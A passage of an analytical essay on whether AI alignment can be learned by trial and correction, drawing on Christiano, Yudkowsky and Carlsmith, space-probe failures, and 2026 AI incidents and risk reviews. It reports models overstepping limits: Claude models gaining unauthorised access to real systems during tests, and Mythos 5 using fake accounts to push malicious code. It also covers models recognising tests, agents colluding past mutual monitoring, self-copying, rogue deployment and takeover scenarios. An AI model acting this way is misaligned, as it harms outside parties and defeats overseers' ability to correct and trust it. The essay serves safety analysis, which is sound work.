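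That proof needs the learner's error to be convex (bowl-shaped), so that going downhill from anywhere leads towards the bottom. Neural networks lack this property, and Christiano concedes that people usually can't prove much about them. He still reasonably expects, but cannot guarantee, a similar result, because whatever makes a good network hard to find should hold back aligned and misaligned networks alike. He also says the experiments he knows of broadly fit the theory.

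The argument also assumes that somebody can score each decision correctly, even though its effects may take years to appear. Christiano doesn't think low stakes make AI safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. An AI could still ruin that world in tiny steps if people didn't understand any of them.

The more serious limitation of test-and-patch is that ρ and k depend partly on the AI. A system that could seize control of important resources in one move would raise ρ to the total value at stake, and one that could corrupt its own retraining would make k infinite. Christiano assumes that neither can happen, so his result gives conditions under which learning from mistakes works but doesn't explain how to maintain them.

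### The update that ended Viking 1

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had expected problems and built it to accept software updates by radio. On November 11, 1982, engineers trying to protect the battery sent an update that accidentally overwrote the antenna-pointing software. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

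In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this story to explain why he expects test-and-patch to fail for superintelligence. Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. He compares the lander's radio to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up but don't make it weightless. The radio let engineers correct some faults, but the lander was still on Mars, and when the radio link itself failed, they had no way to reach it.

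His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A superintelligence that turned against people could kill everyone, and then nobody could try again.
2. Developers can therefore learn only from experiments that people survive, which means experiments on systems too weak to kill everyone.
3. A system that is strong enough will be in a different situation and, if it reasons correctly, will know it. Its predecessors' good behaviour is then poor evidence, just as lending somebody ten dollars won't reveal whether to trust them with a billion.
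4. New and poorly understood designs usually fail the first time people rely on them in earnest, even after careful testing.
5. People understand the reasoning inside AI systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.
6. So an attempt with anything like today's methods would fail, and nobody should make one.

Yudkowsky supports the fourth step with the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the chemistry and had flown probes before, but tests on Earth could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

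A project can be unrecoverable even if most errors within it are recoverable. Yudkowsky therefore sees a fallacy of composition in the common reply that AI developers will make many mistakes and recover from most of them. In 1940, France could fight on after losing a soldier, but it couldn't start again from 1929 after losing the war. If a project meets 1,000 serious faults and has an independent 99.9% chance of recovering from each, it has only about a 37% chance of recovering from all of them.

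He also uses the example of the Maginot Line, the chain of forts France built before that war. One commenter, drawing on military historians, objects that the forts were meant to push a German attack into Belgium, where France wanted a single decisive battle. The forts did this, but France lost the battle. Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one try and won.

That second objection means that having only one try does not by itself make failure likely, because a single attempt can still be very likely to succeed. The forecast of failure has to come from the claims about how different the decisive case will be and how little people understand the technology. Yudkowsky offers analogies for both in this essay, but does not estimate either.

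### Whether there must be a first critical try

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) whether people will ever have to make such a try. He starts with a broad definition. An action is a critical try with respect to an assumption when it relies on that assumption and would be disastrous if the assumption were false. Sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the water not being poisoned, but people take that risk every day because poison is so unlikely.

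For AI, he focuses on the moment when a system gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, people are safe from a takeover whatever the system's goals, but afterwards their safety depends on what it chooses to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would lead to disaster | How people might prevent AI from having it |
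|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to try together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and limit their contact |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short period | Hard to prevent, because limiting contact isn't enough |
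| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid ever giving one agent a unilateral advantage, and should try to. Coordination between agents is harder to deal with, because the natural defence against a powerful agent is another powerful agent. Suppose a company uses agent B to block agent A's hacking and agent C to review A's work. No agent could take over alone, but the three together might. The company could reduce this risk by relying more on human reviewers and on non-agent tools whose properties people can verify. It could also cut the agents off from each other, though such isolation failed for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

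Agents can also act together without communicating. A war might give many of them the same opportunity at once, or one agent's visible attempt might prompt others to join in. The time between escapes matters a lot. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but they have much less chance of doing so if the gap is a few days.

A critical try isn't strictly inevitable, but Carlsmith expects that some group of agents will probably gain a coordination advantage if AI development continues unabated. People may not recognise when this happens, because each new system may be only slightly more likely than the last to succeed in a takeover attempt, so there may be no clear first critical try.

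There may also be several critical tries. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay guesses that a single try would fail a third of the time, even without problems such as competition between companies. If that guess is right, two independent tries would include at least one failure 56% of the time. Smaller risks also add up. A 1% risk with each new generation of AI comes to about 18% over twenty generations.

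### What weaker systems can teach

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. In May 1969, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and returned. The first landing therefore added only the last part of the descent, under the same gravity and with nearly the same equipment.

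Yudkowsky accepts that space probes succeed more often than not, and credits engineers who attempt only what known science strongly implies will work. He writes that an aerospace engineer asked for a contagious virus that safely stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like.

CubeSats, small satellites that universities often build from off-the-shelf parts, give a rough idea of how much experience helps. According to a former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay, about half of those launched up to 2009 either never made contact or lost it within days. The figure later dropped to about 20%, which the engineer credits partly to serious companies launching many copies of one design and partly to builders buying parts that had already worked in space. A satellite on its first flight can therefore benefit from other satellites'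 failures. The lessons carry over well because builders can reuse the design of a part that worked in orbit without changing it, whereas training a new AI model can change any of its weights.

Experience can also fail to teach a lesson that would be easy to apply. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes how Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. Brakes are easy to understand, but pumps don't need them, so seventy years of experience with pumps had not revealed the problem. The essay warns that superintelligence could have a similar fault, one that is easy to fix but fatal the first time it appears.

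One commenter objects that AI develops more continuously than this, because developers will train many smaller systems of similar design before they build the one that matters. A new fatal fault could appear at any step, but that doesn't make one likely. The criticism is fair because the essay's full title predicts that we will probably die, and the story of the brakes shows only that we might.

Small steps help most when somebody knows how the results change with size. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters remarks that if a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it's no use testing one a tenth as powerful first and then one twice as powerful as that. Before the first atomic test, physicists who had this worry relied on calculations showing that such a fire would lose energy faster than it produced it. Aircraft designers can learn from small models in wind tunnels because they know how airflow depends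 on size. AI developers have fairly reliable formulas for how a model's prediction errors shrink as the model grows, but none for whether its aims stay the same.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, gives a more hopeful reply in the comments. He agrees that every level of capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, but thinks people can reduce that chance substantially by preparing with weaker AIs, which includes studying how those systems go wrong, strengthening the world's defences and having the systems do safety research. He considers his disagreement with Yudkowsky quantitative, since both believe developers can learn from weaker systems but differ over whether developers will learn enough.

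### Keeping the stakes low by design

A developer can also try to limit the harm that a failure on the critical try would cause. In the numerical example, capping the harm from one decision at 1 unit instead of 100 reduces the possible loss from everything to 1% of everything. Retraining ten times as often reduces it by a further factor of ten. In practice, a developer might cap how much money an agent can spend, require human approval for irreversible actions, and release each new model to a few users at first.

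These limits make an agent less useful, because useful work involves many irreversible actions. An agent that needs approval for each one can't send an email or sign for a delivery by itself. The limits also apply only to actions that somebody recognises as dangerous. The Viking engineers, for example, would not have sent their update if they had known what it would overwrite.

Their mistake suggests that no single change should be able to disable both a system and the means of repairing it. Many phones follow this rule by keeping the old operating system in a separate part of memory until the new one has started properly. AI developers can similarly store earlier versions of a model and keep control of the machines that run it. This protects well against accidents, but less well against a system that has copied itself elsewhere or persuaded its operators not to switch it off.

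Someone also has to be willing to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right about the policy, developers can rely on stopping only if they will do it when a competitor is close behind.

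### The failures of 2026

Developers could investigate and try again after the AI incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, but they were not as good at noticing failures.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other cases as serious.

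Seven months is a long delay by the standards of Christiano's bound. A service that makes a million decisions a day would make more than 200 million before any retraining on the failure could begin. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes a fault that lasted even longer, a gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that the company failed to notice for eleven months. The wider search of transcripts is reassuring, though it relied on Claude to recognise its own misbehaviour.

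It's also hard to know what to learn from these failures. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. If Claude thought it was attacking a practice target, the test environment needs to be better, but if it realised the target was real and carried on, it needs different training. According to Calvin's list in Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back.

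The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience when it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

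AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. This is a sensible change to the test, but it doesn't change the model. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test more often. If they recognised the test, the improvement could disappear in real use.

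### Safe because it could not succeed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, relies partly on test-and-patch. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment in the current ones unlikely. It treats reversible and irreversible threats in separate arguments, and lists as one limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report.

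METR reviewed that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

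The review was fairly light because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

If people are safe because the models can't do enough harm, their safety depends heavily on measuring what the models can do. Carlsmith points out that relying on the claim that models can't do enough harm is itself a critical try with respect to that claim. The measurements are getting harder to make. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged from other evidence that the model was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

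By November, the margin of safety looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had also found it plausible that AI agents inside companies had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission.

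None of this contradicts the verdict that the risk was low in July. But that verdict depended on the models' limited capabilities, so developers will need other grounds for trusting later, more capable models. Their evidence will have to come largely from experience with models that could not have taken over.

Developers may not be able to tell from that experience whether a system shares their aims or would take over if it could but knows that it can't. Both kinds of system have reason to behave well. If developers start out 90% confident that a system shares their aims, a year of good behaviour that was equally likely from either kind leaves their confidence at 90%.

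Real systems have not been so careful. The models in the 2026 incidents misbehaved where people could find out, and people did, although sometimes late. This supports learning from weaker systems, because a system with poor judgment may reveal bad aims before it is strong enough to achieve them. One of Yudkowsky's commenters notes that an attempted takeover is a critical try for the AI too. A failed attempt would be a clear warning, if people took it as one. The same commenter worries that developers might treat early attempts as ordinary security problems, fix the security, and leave later systems a record of what didn't work.

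Some lessons should carry over whatever a system's goals are. Developers can find out whether their searches cover every transcript, whether a sealed environment is really sealed and whether they can restore an earlier model quickly. It's much harder to learn how a system would act if it could win. A developer might try to convince a weak system that it could win, but current models are good at telling tests from real use.

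Another approach is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. If researchers could read a system's aims, they wouldn't have to wait for it to get an opportunity to act on them. But they would have to develop the method on weaker systems, for instance by training some with known bad aims and checking that the method finds them. They would still need reasons to believe that it works on stronger systems. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay hopes that interpretability will catch the problem in time and so turn a fatal failure into an ordinary one. Another replies that the developer might carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up.
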